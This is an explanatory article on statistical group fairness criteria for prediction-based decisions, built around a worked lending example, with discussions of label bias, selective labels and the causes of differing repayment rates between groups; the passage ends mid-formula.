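# Group fairness criteria for automated decisions: equal treatment, equality of opportunity and the problem of correlated outcomes

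## What a group fairness criterion compares

Group fairness criteria are statistical tests of whether a way of making decisions treats groups of people alike. The groups are usually those named in discrimination law, such as races, sexes or age bands. The decisions rest on predictions. A bank tries to predict who will repay a loan, a court who will turn up for trial, and an employer who will do the job well. Software now makes many of these predictions, but the tests apply just as well to the decisions of a loan officer with a rulebook.

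To apply a criterion, an auditor calculates one number for each group, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, and compares the results. Criteria differ in which number they use, so the same decisions can pass one and fail another. These conflicts mostly arise when the outcome the decision-maker wants to predict is more common in one group than in another. Groups often differ in this way, and often because of how society has treated them.

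### From a score to a decision

A lender wants to know whether an applicant would repay a loan. This is the *outcome*, Y, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if they would default. The lender can't see Y in advance, so it estimates the chance that Y is 1 from information such as income and credit history. This estimate is the applicant's *score*, S. The lender approves everyone whose score reaches a chosen *threshold* and refuses the rest. The approval or refusal is the *decision*, D. The *group*, or sensitive attribute, is the characteristic across which an auditor compares decisions. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members for whom Y is 1.

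Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, set up the problem in nearly these terms and list what the set-up leaves out. A real lender could offer a longer loan at lower interest instead of just approving or refusing the application. The set-up also counts every mistaken refusal the same, although being refused a loan for a degree probably does more harm than being refused one for a holiday home.

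A score is easily confused with the decision based on it. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues that fairness is a property of the decision, because a prediction affects no one until somebody acts on it. The distinction matters in practice because a lender can change its results on most of the tests by moving its threshold, without changing its scores.

### A lender with two groups of applicants

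Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B. It sorts them into three bands using a score that does not use group membership.

| Score band | Applicants in A | Applicants in B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% repay | 450 | 200 |
| 50% repay | 350 | 350 |
| 10% repay | 200 | 450 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 600 | 400 |

Within each band, members of A and B repay at the same rate. The groups differ only in how many members are in each band, which gives A a base rate of 60% and B a base rate of 40%. Repayment is therefore a *correlated outcome*, an outcome whose base rate differs between groups. We can't tell from these numbers why the base rates differ.

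The lender gains 1 on every loan that a borrower repays and loses 3 on every default. If an applicant repays with probability p, the lender expects to make p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, which is positive only when p is above 75%. A loan in the top band brings in 0.6 on average, one in the middle band loses 1, and one in the bottom band loses 2.6. So the lender approves only the top band, making 650 loans and a profit of 390.

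Crossing the decision with the outcome gives four cells, which statisticians call a confusion matrix.

| | Would repay (Y=1) | Would default (Y=0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (D=1) | True positives: A 405, B 180 | False positives: A 45, B 20 | A 450, B 200 |
| Refused (D=0) | False negatives: A 195, B 220 | True negatives: A 355, B 580 | A 550, B 800 |
| Total | A 600, B 400 | A 400, B 600 | A 1,000, B 1,000 |

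A real lender could not fill in the "refused" row, because it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. In this example, those outcomes are stipulated.

The word "positive" also means different things in different settings. In lending, a positive outcome is good and a positive decision benefits the applicant. For a parole board, however, the "positive" outcome may be that the parolee commits a new crime, as Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) point out in *Fairness Metrics*. A false positive at the bank is somebody who got a loan and defaulted on it. If a court detains the people it classes as likely offenders, a false positive is somebody it locked up who would not have offended. Different people therefore have grounds for complaint in the two cases, even though the formula is the same.

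Every rate in this field is one cell, or one total, divided by another total, and the denominator largely determines what the rate measures. The *selection rate* is the share of all applicants who are approved, which is 45% in A (450 of 1,000) and 20% in B (200 of 1,000). The *true positive rate* is the share of repayers who are approved, which is 67.5% in A (405 of 600) and 45% in B (180 of 400). The *false positive rate* is the share of defaulters who are approved, which is 11.25% in A (45 of 400) and 3.3% in B (20 of 600).

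Those last two rates group people by whether they would repay, while *precision* is the share of approved applicants who repay. Of the 450 people the lender approved in A, 405 repay, and of the 200 it approved in B, 180 do, so precision is 90% in both groups. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that rates conditional on the outcome are closer to the applicant's point of view ("I would have repaid; what were my chances?") and rates conditional on the decision are closer to the lender's, since the lender knows only the decision at the time.

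### One table, several verdicts

Each criterion can be written as a one-line formula, in which P(D=1 ∣ A) is the share of group A that the lender approves. Any further condition after the bar limits the calculation to members of the group who meet it.

| Criterion | Holds when | Formula | This lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Everyone faces the same rule and group is not an input | D depends on X alone, where X leaves out group | Holds |
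| Demographic parity | Selection rates are equal | P(D=1 ∣ A) = P(D=1 ∣ B) | Fails: 45%, 20% |
| Conditional demographic parity | Selection rates are equal among people who match on a chosen feature W | P(D=1 ∣ W=w, A) = P(D=1 ∣ W=w, B) | Holds if W is the score band |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rates are equal | P(D=1 ∣ Y=1, A) = P(D=1 ∣ Y=1, B) | Fails: 67.5%, 45% |
| Equalized odds | True and false positive rates are both equal | P(D=1 ∣ Y=y, A) = P(D=1 ∣ Y=y, B) for y = 0 and 1 | Fails on both |
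| Predictive parity | Precision is equal | P(Y=1 ∣ D=1, A) = P(Y=1 ∣ D=1, B) | Holds: 90%, 90% |
| Calibration within groups | A score of s means a chance of s in every group | P(Y=1 ∣ S=s, A) = P(Y=1 ∣ S=s, B) = s | Holds |
| Equal accuracy | The share of correct decisions is equal | P(D=Y ∣ A) = P(D=Y ∣ B) | Holds: 76%, 76% |

So the lender can truthfully report that it ignored group membership, that its scores mean the same thing for everyone and that its borrowers in A and B are equally reliable. A member of B who would have repaid can reply, also truthfully, that members of A who would have repaid were one and a half times as likely to get a loan. With base rates of 60% and 40% and a score that is good but imperfect, no rule would satisfy every line of the table.

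Some of the lender's passes depend on how errors are counted or how the criterion is defined. The lender passes equal accuracy because it makes 240 mistakes in each group, but the mix of mistakes differs. In A, it refuses 195 people who would have repaid and approves 45 who default, while in B the figures are 220 and 20. It also passes predictive parity, but Garg and colleagues note that some authors use that name for a stricter condition, under which refusals must also be equally reliable across groups. The lender fails this stricter condition, since 64.5% of the people it refused in A would have defaulted, compared with 72.5% in B. The rates differ because the refused applicants in each group include 350 people from the middle band, but only 200 from the bottom band in A and 450 in B.

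Even the equal precision depends on the threshold. If a default cost the lender only 0.5 instead of 3, loans to the middle band would be profitable, and the lender would approve 800 people in A and 550 in B. Precision would then be 72.5% in A and 64.5% in B, although the scores and their calibration would not have changed. Calibration is a property of the score, so it doesn't depend on the threshold, whereas most of the other criteria describe how the score is used.

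Exact equality is rare in real data, so auditors report the size of the gap. The course text *Group Fairness Metrics* gives the two usual measures, a difference and a ratio. The lender's selection rates differ by 25 percentage points and have a ratio of 0.44.

An auditor can check all of these criteria, except equal treatment and the conditional version of demographic parity, without knowing how the lender reached its decisions. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such criteria "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint distribution of group, outcome and decision (or score). The auditor needs only those three columns of data, which helps when a company keeps its model secret. But two lenders with very different reasons for their decisions can produce the same data, and these criteria would then give both the same result.

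### Names, and two senses of "equal treatment"

Papers often use different names for the same criterion. Demographic parity is also called statistical parity and, confusingly, "group fairness", while some papers call equalized odds "error rate balance". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) sorts the main criteria into three families that have become fairly standard. Independence (e.g. demographic parity) means that the prediction carries no information about group. Separation (e.g. equalized odds) means that the prediction carries no information about group among people with the same outcome. Sufficiency (e.g. calibration) means that the outcome carries no information about group among people with the same prediction.

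"Equal treatment" causes the most confusion, because authors use it for two things that can conflict. In ordinary and legal speech, it usually means that a decision-maker applies one rule to everybody and ignores their group. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, complain that machine-learning researchers adopted the phrase but measured it as equal outcomes (demographic parity). *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) similarly lists a measure called "disparate treatment", the legal term for treating people differently because of their group, but gives a formula that compares each group's selection rate with the overall selection rate. Our lender would score badly on that measure even though it never looked at anyone's group.

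*Machine Learning and the Meaning of Equal Treatment* (2021) distinguishes equality of treatment from equality of outcome, which seems the better approach. From here on, equal treatment means that the decision-maker applies the same rule to everyone and does not use group membership as an input. Ferrara's definition is stricter because it also rules out indirect dependence on group through proxies, which are features such as a postal code that reveal group membership without naming it. "Treatment equality" is a different criterion that compares the ratio of false negatives to false positives, which for the lender is 4.3 in A and 11 in B.

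### Individual fairness

All these comparisons are between averages, which can be equal even when particular people are treated unfairly. A lender could equalize selection rates by approving the best applicants in group A and choosing applicants at random in group B. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposes comparing pairs of people instead, on the principle that people who are similar for the purpose at hand should get similar treatment.

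To make that exact they need a measure of how different any two people are for the task, a distance d between 0 (no relevant difference) and 1. They also let the decision-maker randomize. For a yes-or-no decision, write p(i) for person i's chance of approval. The condition is then

|p(i) − p(j)| ≤ d(i, j) for every pair of people i and j.

Two applicants at distance 0.1 may differ in their chances of a loan by at most ten percentage points.

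The condition is stricter than it looks, because it rules out any sharp cut-off between people whom the metric puts close together. Suppose the distance between two of the lender's applicants is the difference between their scores. Applicants in the same band are at distance zero, and the lender treats them identically, as the condition requires. But a top-band and a middle-band applicant are only 0.4 apart, and the first is certain to get a loan while the second has no chance, so the lender's rule fails the condition.

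Individual fairness does not guarantee equal selection rates either. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap in selection rates an individually fair rule can produce between two groups equals the "earthmover distance" between them, roughly the least average distance people would have to move for one group to look like the other. To turn A into B, 250 of every 1,000 people must move from the top band to the bottom, a distance of 0.8 each, which averages 0.2 over the group. An individually fair rule could therefore approve A at a rate 20 percentage points higher than B. When the groups are nearly alike under the metric, the gap must be small, so individual fairness produces something close to demographic parity without a separate requirement.

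The weak point is the metric. Somebody has to decide how alike two applicants are, and most of what people disagree about is part of that decision. Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying the metric is among the hardest parts of their proposal. They want the metric to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization might propose it. Group criteria don't need a similarity metric, which probably explains much of their popularity.

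### Where the criteria came from

Most of these ideas are older than the machine-learning literature. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace them to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which barred discrimination by employers and by institutions that take federal money, including universities. Employers and universities relied on standardized tests, and psychologists who worked on testing tried to define what makes a test unfair.

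In 1966 Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination as giving people with equal chances of succeeding in a job unequal chances of getting it, which is close to individual fairness. In the same years Anne Cleary defined a test as biased against a group if predictions from a line fitted to everybody are consistently too low for that group's members. She compared test scores with college grades at three colleges and found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT, the American college entrance test, predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to get.

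Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that fairness depends on how an institution uses a test. He wanted the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, to be the same in each group. The lender fails this standard because the ratio is 0.75 in group A (450 approvals for 600 repayers) and 0.5 in group B (200 for 400). Richard Darlington showed the same year that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria conflict except in special cases. Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, and Robert Linn described equal precision that year without endorsing it. In 1976, Petersen and Novick described what people now call equalized odds.

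Research on fairness criteria then mostly stopped. Several of the researchers had concluded that choosing between criteria meant choosing between values, which could not be done with statistics, and Cole wrote in 2001 that the results had been "ultimately disappointing". Meanwhile, the US Employment Service began in 1981 to rank job-seekers' test scores within their own ethnic group. Critics called this method race-norming, and Congress banned it in 1991. Computer scientists took up the subject again around 2011 and reinvented many of the earlier criteria. For example, the criterion that Hardt and colleagues named equal opportunity in 2016 is the one Cole proposed in 1973.

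## Choosing the outcome the system will predict

Most of the criteria compare decisions with outcomes, so an auditor needs to know who repaid, reoffended or fell ill. In the formulas, this outcome, Y, is taken as fact, and Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, calls it the "ground truth". In practice, the auditor relies on database records of Y, and any errors in them affect the true positive rates, precision and calibration calculated from them. Demographic parity is unaffected because it doesn't use the outcome.

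Developers call the recorded outcome a *label*, and systematic error in it *label bias*. This can happen when the developer predicts a substitute, such as the cost of a patient's care instead of their illness. It can also happen when officials record the same event more often in one group, as when police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily and so arrest a larger share of the offenders there. Outcomes may also be known only for people whom somebody has already selected, which researchers call the *selective labels* problem. Inputs can contain errors too, but these are separate from errors in the label. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives the example of judging job stability by days worked in the past three years, which counts against women who took maternity leave.

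### When the record misses repayments

Suppose everyone the lender refuses borrows elsewhere, so that a credit bureau has an outcome for all 2,000 applicants. The bureau's records for group A are complete, but it misses a quarter of the repayers in group B, perhaps because many of them pay through a local agent that doesn't report to it. The bureau records 400 repayers in B, so the real number is about 533.

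The missing 133 must be among the 600 people in B whom the bureau lists as defaulting. At most 20 of them can be in the top band, because the bureau lists only 20 defaults there. These two facts limit what the lender's true results could be.

| Measure | From the record | In truth |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate in B | 40% | 53.3% |
| Gap in base rates | 20 points | 6.7 points |
| Selection rate in B | 20% | 20% |
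| True positive rate in B | 45% | 34% to 37.5% |
| Gap in true positive rates | 22.5 points | 30 to 34 points |
| Precision in B | 90% | 90% to 100% |

The groups are therefore more alike than they appear in the record, but the lender treats B's repayers worse than the recorded rates indicate, because it refused most of the repayers whom the bureau missed. If the lender approved 180 of B's middle-band applicants at random to close the recorded gap, the recorded true positive rates would match at 67.5%, but B's actual rate would be between 51% and 65%.

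The lender may also be missing out on profit. If all the missing repayers were in the middle band, 88% of B's applicants in that band would repay, and lending to all 350 of them would add 183 to the lender's profit of 390. The score would still look calibrated, because the record shows 50% repaying in both groups.

An auditor cannot detect any of this from the recorded data without outside information, because the database would contain exactly the same rows if 40% of B repaid and the bureau's records were accurate.

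Researchers can test how flawed labels distort fairness measurements by deliberately damaging the labels and keeping a clean copy. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) did this with models that trace outlines in images, using datasets that included CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. As the level of damage in CelebA rose from 50% to 75%, the accuracy gap between groups narrowed from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured against the damaged labels, but grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points against the clean ones. A developer who relied on the damaged labels while trying to close the gap could easily have widened it.

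### A substitute outcome: cost in place of illness

The best-known case of a bad substitute is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, 2019). The developer trained it on insurance claims, without race as an input, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the extra care if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

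Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial algorithm works. Here they had its inputs, its scores and the outcome it was trained to predict, along with health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. So they could test the same score against two outcomes.

The score was well calibrated for cost but not for health. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

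The two results are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost had to understate Black patients' illness. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower cost, including poorer access to transport, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Their count of illnesses relies on diagnoses, which also require seeing a doctor, so it probably understates the difference in illness between Black and White patients too.

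The study's often-quoted estimate that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5% comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. To do this, they used patients' actual later health, which no hospital knows in advance. Their other experiment, in which they trained three new models in the same way and changed only the label, is a better guide to what a developer could achieve.

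| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, but it also meant finding fewer of the most expensive patients. Doctors' discretion had a much smaller effect. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with the same scores. If the hospital had enrolled the same number of patients by worst predicted health, 29.2% would have been Black.

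After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million patients. The manufacturer found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together they tried predicting a new outcome that combined health and cost, which reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The paper didn't name the product, but New York regulators identified it as Impact Pro, software from the insurer UnitedHealth. They wrote to the company, telling it to either show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it, as Fox 5 NY reported in *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. UnitedHealth defended the product, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

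The study's method also works in other settings. An auditor takes people with the same score and compares the groups on a second measure that is closer to what the decision-maker cares about. An employer that predicts supervisors' ratings, for example, could compare the output of workers from different groups who have the same predicted rating. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, from 2025, proposes a metric for catching a bad label before anyone builds the full system. The metric is based on how readily a model learns from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, it differed by 0.47 between Black and White patients when the label was cost, but the difference was not statistically significant when the label was chronic conditions. The developer still has to think of the better label and have data on it.

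### Unequal recording: arrest in place of offending

Courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the data record only whether the defendant was arrested or convicted. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) describes two studies that measured the difference between offending and what police record. In Seattle, researchers used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. Police arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than White people who did, because they concentrated their resources in certain places. Another team used the movement of mobile phones to measure speeding, and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for how much people sped. Both teams detected unequal recording by using a second source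 of data that didn't depend on the police.

This kind of error also changes which inputs a developer should use. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offenses, because offenses there are more likely to lead to arrest. If neighbourhood has little effect on offending, that person is less likely to offend again but may be more likely to be arrested. In that case, a model trained to predict arrests with neighbourhood as an input will wrongly rate them as more likely to offend.

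Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a condition. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded one, X the features already in the model and Z one extra feature. They prove that leaving Z out gives better predictions of Y, measured by mean squared error, if

E[Cov(Y, Z ∣ X)] and E[Cov(Y′, Z ∣ X)] have opposite signs,

provided that the model's prediction is linear in Z. In words, Z should go if it points one way for the record and the other way for the truth, among people who are otherwise alike. The developer can calculate the second quantity but usually has to guess the first. Using 25,918 felony arrests from a US county, the researchers had to simulate true offending. Adding location made predictions worse under some of their assumptions and better under others.

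The health-care data include a measure of illness, which allowed a further test of how well models identified high-need patients. A model trained to predict cost from 150 features identified fewer of these patients than one that used only 128 and excluded demographics and past spending. The smaller model also selected more Black patients at every programme size. This goes against the common advice to give a model all the data available.

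The damage from label bias also depends on how easily a model can tell the groups apart. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that label bias widened equal-opportunity gaps most in datasets whose features strongly revealed group membership. In two datasets with weaker proxies, even the maximum label bias made no significant difference. Removing proxies can therefore limit how much of the label error a model learns, but the recorded outcomes used to test the model are still wrong.

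### Outcomes seen only for people who were selected

Selective labels are easier to notice, because the database has blanks where outcomes should be. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to explain the problem. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have appeared in court or committed another crime, which is what the risk score is meant to predict. Similarly, a lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, unless they borrow elsewhere and it can find out what happened.

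Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the equal-opportunity gap is always zero when it is measured only on people whose outcomes are known. The lender would find that it approved 405 of 405 known repayers in A and 180 of 180 in B, a true positive rate of 100% in both groups. The real gap in the original example is 22.5 percentage points.

Training only on accepted people can fail just as badly. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a case in which the model accepts only one type of person, all of whom succeed. Retraining on those successes pushes the model to the most extreme setting allowed, because the training data contain no failures.

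Another option is to fill the blanks with predictions. Valdrighi and colleagues show what this does to the measured gap in base rates:

measured gap = true gap + (r_A × e_A − r_B × e_B),

where r is the share of a group that the lender refuses and e is the average error of the predictions for those people. Suppose the predictions understate repayment by 10 points among refused applicants in both groups. The lender refuses 55% of A and 80% of B, so the error lowers A's base rate by 5.5 points and B's by 8. The measured gap becomes 22.5 points instead of 20, even though the predictions are equally bad for both groups.

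Without predictions or further assumptions, the lender can conclude from its approved borrowers only that A's base rate is between 40.5% and 95.5%, and B's between 18% and 98%. The lower figures assume that none of the refused applicants would have repaid, and the upper figures assume that all of them would have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives assumptions under which such quantities can be determined. Among people with the same recorded features, selection must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of person must have some chance of selection. The first condition can fail when a judge notices something in court that isn't in the file. Our lender breaks the second, because it never approves anyone from the lower two bands.

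### Remedies and their costs

Using several outcomes is a good start where the data exist, since disagreement between them shows how much depends on the choice. Doing so requires people who know the field, and someone has to decide how much weight each outcome gets. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes earlier work that uses statistical models to estimate the underlying quantity behind error-prone measures. But if all the measures of health depend on seeing a doctor, they may all be wrong in the same direction.

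Auditing a sample of the record can take surprisingly little work. The lender could choose 100 of B's 600 recorded defaulters at random and check their bank statements. About 22 would have repaid, which, allowing for sampling error, would put B's base rate between roughly 48% and 58%, clearly above the recorded 40%. The same check in A would find no unrecorded repayments. The main difficulty is getting access to reliable evidence, and for some outcomes there isn't any. Unreported crimes, for example, appear in no official file, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest testing a wide range of assumptions about them.

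A lender can address selective labels by randomly approving some applicants it would otherwise refuse. If it approved one in ten from each of the lower bands, it would make 135 extra loans and lose 239 on them, or 61% of its profit. Limiting the experiment to the middle band would cut the loss to 70, but repayment in the bottom band would remain unknown. Borrowers who default may also be harmed, and a court that released defendants at random would put other people at risk.

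Courts can learn from differences between judges, since a lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict one would detain. In medicine, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' estimates of how patients would have recovered when treatment decisions made this impossible to observe. It evaluates these uncertain cases separately from those with known outcomes, because the experts may be wrong.

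Random approvals do not correct unequal recording. If a quarter of B's repayments still go unrecorded, the lender will count some of the new borrowers who repay as having defaulted.

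## Finding out why outcomes differ between groups

Suppose the lender's corrected records still show that 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay. The difference is real, but the lender doesn't know what caused it. People who agree on the figures often disagree about what would be fair because they explain the gap differently.

### How past exclusion can affect repayment today

The most detailed evidence on repayment comes from the United States. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit-bureau files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people. By age 30, 73% of Black Americans had been at least 90 days late on an account in the previous four years, compared with 36% of White Americans. The figure was 62% for people whose parents were in the poorest fifth by income and 20% for those whose parents were in the richest fifth.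 The most common late payments were on household bills, such as phone and electricity, rather than loans. These bills have standard terms, so worse terms for Black customers probably explain little of the gap.

Long exclusion from mortgages is part of the background. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2022) studies the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a US agency that has insured home loans since the 1930s. It shows that from the start the FHA did not insure mortgages in the low-income city neighbourhoods where the vast majority of urban Black Americans lived. This made it harder for families there to buy a home and build wealth to pass on.

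Another agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), graded neighbourhoods from A to D for lending risk and coloured the D areas red on its maps, which is probably where the word "redlining" comes from. In *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021) find that the maps lowered home ownership and house values and increased segregation in later decades. In *The Long-Run Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps on Place-Based Measures*, Aaronson, Faber and colleagues (2020) look for effects on people living today by comparing areas within a quarter of a mile of a border between two grades. They use other borders with similar earlier differences as a control group, and find that average credit scores are now 8 to 9 points lower on the lower-graded side.

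Economists disagree about how much of this the maps caused. Fishback and colleagues find that the HOLC lent widely in these neighbourhoods and to Black homeowners, and that the FHA was already avoiding them before the maps existed. Fishback, LaVoice, Shertzer and Walsh estimate that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4% to 20% of the concentration of Black households in the lowest-rated zones. The border studies may therefore be measuring the effects of the FHA's policies, or of older differences between neighbourhoods. But the evidence that the FHA excluded these areas doesn't depend on the maps, and comparing people who live half a mile apart probably misses much of the effect of excluding whole districts.

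Researchers also disagree about how much inherited wealth explains racial wealth gaps. *The limited role of intergenerational transfers for understanding racial wealth disparities*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, finds that inheritances and gifts account for 13% to 16% of the gaps between White and non-White families, and for considerably less after allowing for earnings and pensions. *Racial Wealth Disparities*, from the same bank, finds that earnings and years of work account for 56% of the average gap between White and Black families. Darity and Lefebvre (2025) object that the Federal Reserve's measure wrongly counts future pension and Social Security income as wealth, and argue that parents' wealth better captures how disadvantage passes down. Controlling for earnings can also hide part of the effect of parents' wealth. If that wealth paid for a better education that led to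 a better job, the calculation attributes the benefit to earnings. Browne, Afework and colleagues (2026), in *Racial Differences in How Inheritances Translate into Wealth in the United States*, find that inheriting increases Black households' net worth by less at every level of wealth.

Differences in money do not explain most of the repayment gap between Black and White Americans. Bakker and colleagues found that people one percentile higher in income in their twenties were 0.35 percentage points less likely to fall seriously behind. The two groups were about 16 percentiles apart, which accounts for 5.5 points of a 37-point gap, or 15%. Adding detailed data on wealth raises the share to 33%. Both shares are upper limits if other things that help people repay tend to go with higher income. A 37-point gap remained among people with incomes above $300,000 in each of five consecutive years,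 although people that rich in their twenties are an unusual group.

Childhood surroundings seem to matter more. The researchers studied children whose families moved once between counties. The earlier a child moved to a place where people pay on time, the less likely that child was to fall behind on payments as an adult. Comparisons between siblings showed the same pattern. Moves after about age 25 made no difference. The researchers estimate that childhood surroundings cause about half of the differences between hometowns, and that only about a tenth of this effect works through higher adult income.

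Some evidence suggests that this extends to the gap between races. White people who grew up in Norfolk County, Massachusetts, repay at similar rates to those who grew up in DuPage County, Illinois, but Black people from Norfolk repay at a rate 32 points higher than Black people from DuPage.

Unequal schooling may be one of the differences between places. American school districts raise much of their money from local property taxes, so schools in areas with low house values can have less to spend. People whose parents didn't finish high school have an average credit score of 638, compared with 725 for those with a college-educated parent. But Bakker and colleagues could not explain the gaps by what people knew about interest and inflation. One of the strongest correlates of repayment across places was how many better-off friends poorer children had, which probably depends on how segregated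 a place is.

### If the lender could predict perfectly

Our lender would still face a choice if it knew exactly who would repay. It would approve 600 people in A and 400 in B, make no mistakes and earn a profit of 1,000. To equalize selection rates, it would have to approve the same number, n, in each group of 1,000. The number of mistakes would then be at least

|600 − n| + |400 − n|,

which is 200 for any n from 400 to 600, and more outside that range.

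| Approved in each group | Repayers refused in A | Defaulters approved in B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 0 | 800 |
| 500 | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| 600 | 0 | 200 | 400 |

The most profitable of these options helps nobody in B. It just takes loans away from 200 people in A who would have repaid.

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, prove in general that if selection rates are equal, accuracy averaged over the two groups can be at most 1 minus half the gap in base rates. Here that limit is 90%, or at least 200 mistakes among 2,000 people. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity on the same grounds. When base rates differ, it rules out a predictor that is always right, which they think can hardly be called discriminatory.

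That argument depends on the assumption that only whether someone would repay should count, which anyone who thinks the lender should make up for past exclusion will reject. Also, 200 is the fewest mistakes a lender with perfect foresight could make under equal selection rates. It doesn't measure how many mistakes equal selection rates would add for a lender with an imperfect score, like ours, which already makes 480.

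### Why an uncertain score widens the gap

The base rates differ by 20 points, but the lender's selection rates differ by 25 (45% in A and 20% in B). The extra five points arise because the lender can't see who would repay, so it judges each applicant by the average for their score band. In A, 405 of the 600 repayers are in the top band, compared with 180 of the 400 in B. The other repayers look riskier than they are, and they make up a larger share of repayers in B.

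We can see why this happens by trying every possible threshold. If the threshold is 10% or lower, the lender approves everyone, and if it is above 90%, the lender approves nobody, so there is no gap in either case. At any threshold in between, the gap is 25 points. Those thresholds cover 80% of the range from 0 to 100%, so the average gap is 0.8 × 25, or 20 points.

For a score that is calibrated within groups, this average always equals the gap in base rates. A perfect predictor gives everybody a score of 0 or 100%, so its gap is 20 points at every threshold. An uncertain score puts people closer to the middle, so the extreme thresholds produce no gap. Some other thresholds must then produce a gap of more than 20 points to keep the average at 20.

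In the worst case, the lender knows nothing about applicants except a feature that reveals their group. Everyone in A then scores 60% and everyone in B scores 40%. With a threshold of 50%, the lender approves all of A and none of B, although the scores are perfectly calibrated.

Hardt and colleagues describe the effect as a score that is more correlated with group than the outcome is. For our lender, group has a correlation of 0.20 with repayment and 0.31 with the score.

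Yeom and Tschantz call it *disparity amplification* when the gap in selection rates between groups exceeds the gap in the true outcome. They prove that equal precision does not prevent it, since the gap in selection rates can be almost 100 percentage points even when approvals and refusals are each equally reliable across groups.

Equalized odds does prevent it, as long as the record is accurate. If both groups have the same true positive rate T and false positive rate F, each group's selection rate is

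F + (T − F) × base rate.

The gap in selection rates is therefore (T − F) × 20 points, which can't be more than 20.

### One set of statistics, two explanations

An auditor cannot always tell from the data whether a score discriminates or just reflects a real difference in circumstances. Hardt and colleagues show this by constructing two scenarios with very different explanations and exactly the same statistics.

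In the first case, the lender has two features. One is financial conduct, which depends on whether a person would repay and is otherwise unrelated to group. The other is the language spoken at home, which reveals group but has no further connection with repayment. Since the groups have different base rates of repayment, the lender can predict repayment better by using language as a proxy for group.

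In the second scenario, the lender uses wealth to predict repayment. Repayment depends only on wealth, and the groups differ in how wealthy they are. Language and group membership would not improve the prediction.

The construction is simple enough to follow in numbers. Let g be +1 for the better-off group and −1 for the other. In the first scenario, 88% of the better-off group would repay and 12% of the other group. Conduct, c, is a noisy measurement centred on +1 for people who would repay and −1 for people who would not. The chance that a person repays is then

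1 / (1 + e^(−2(c + g))),

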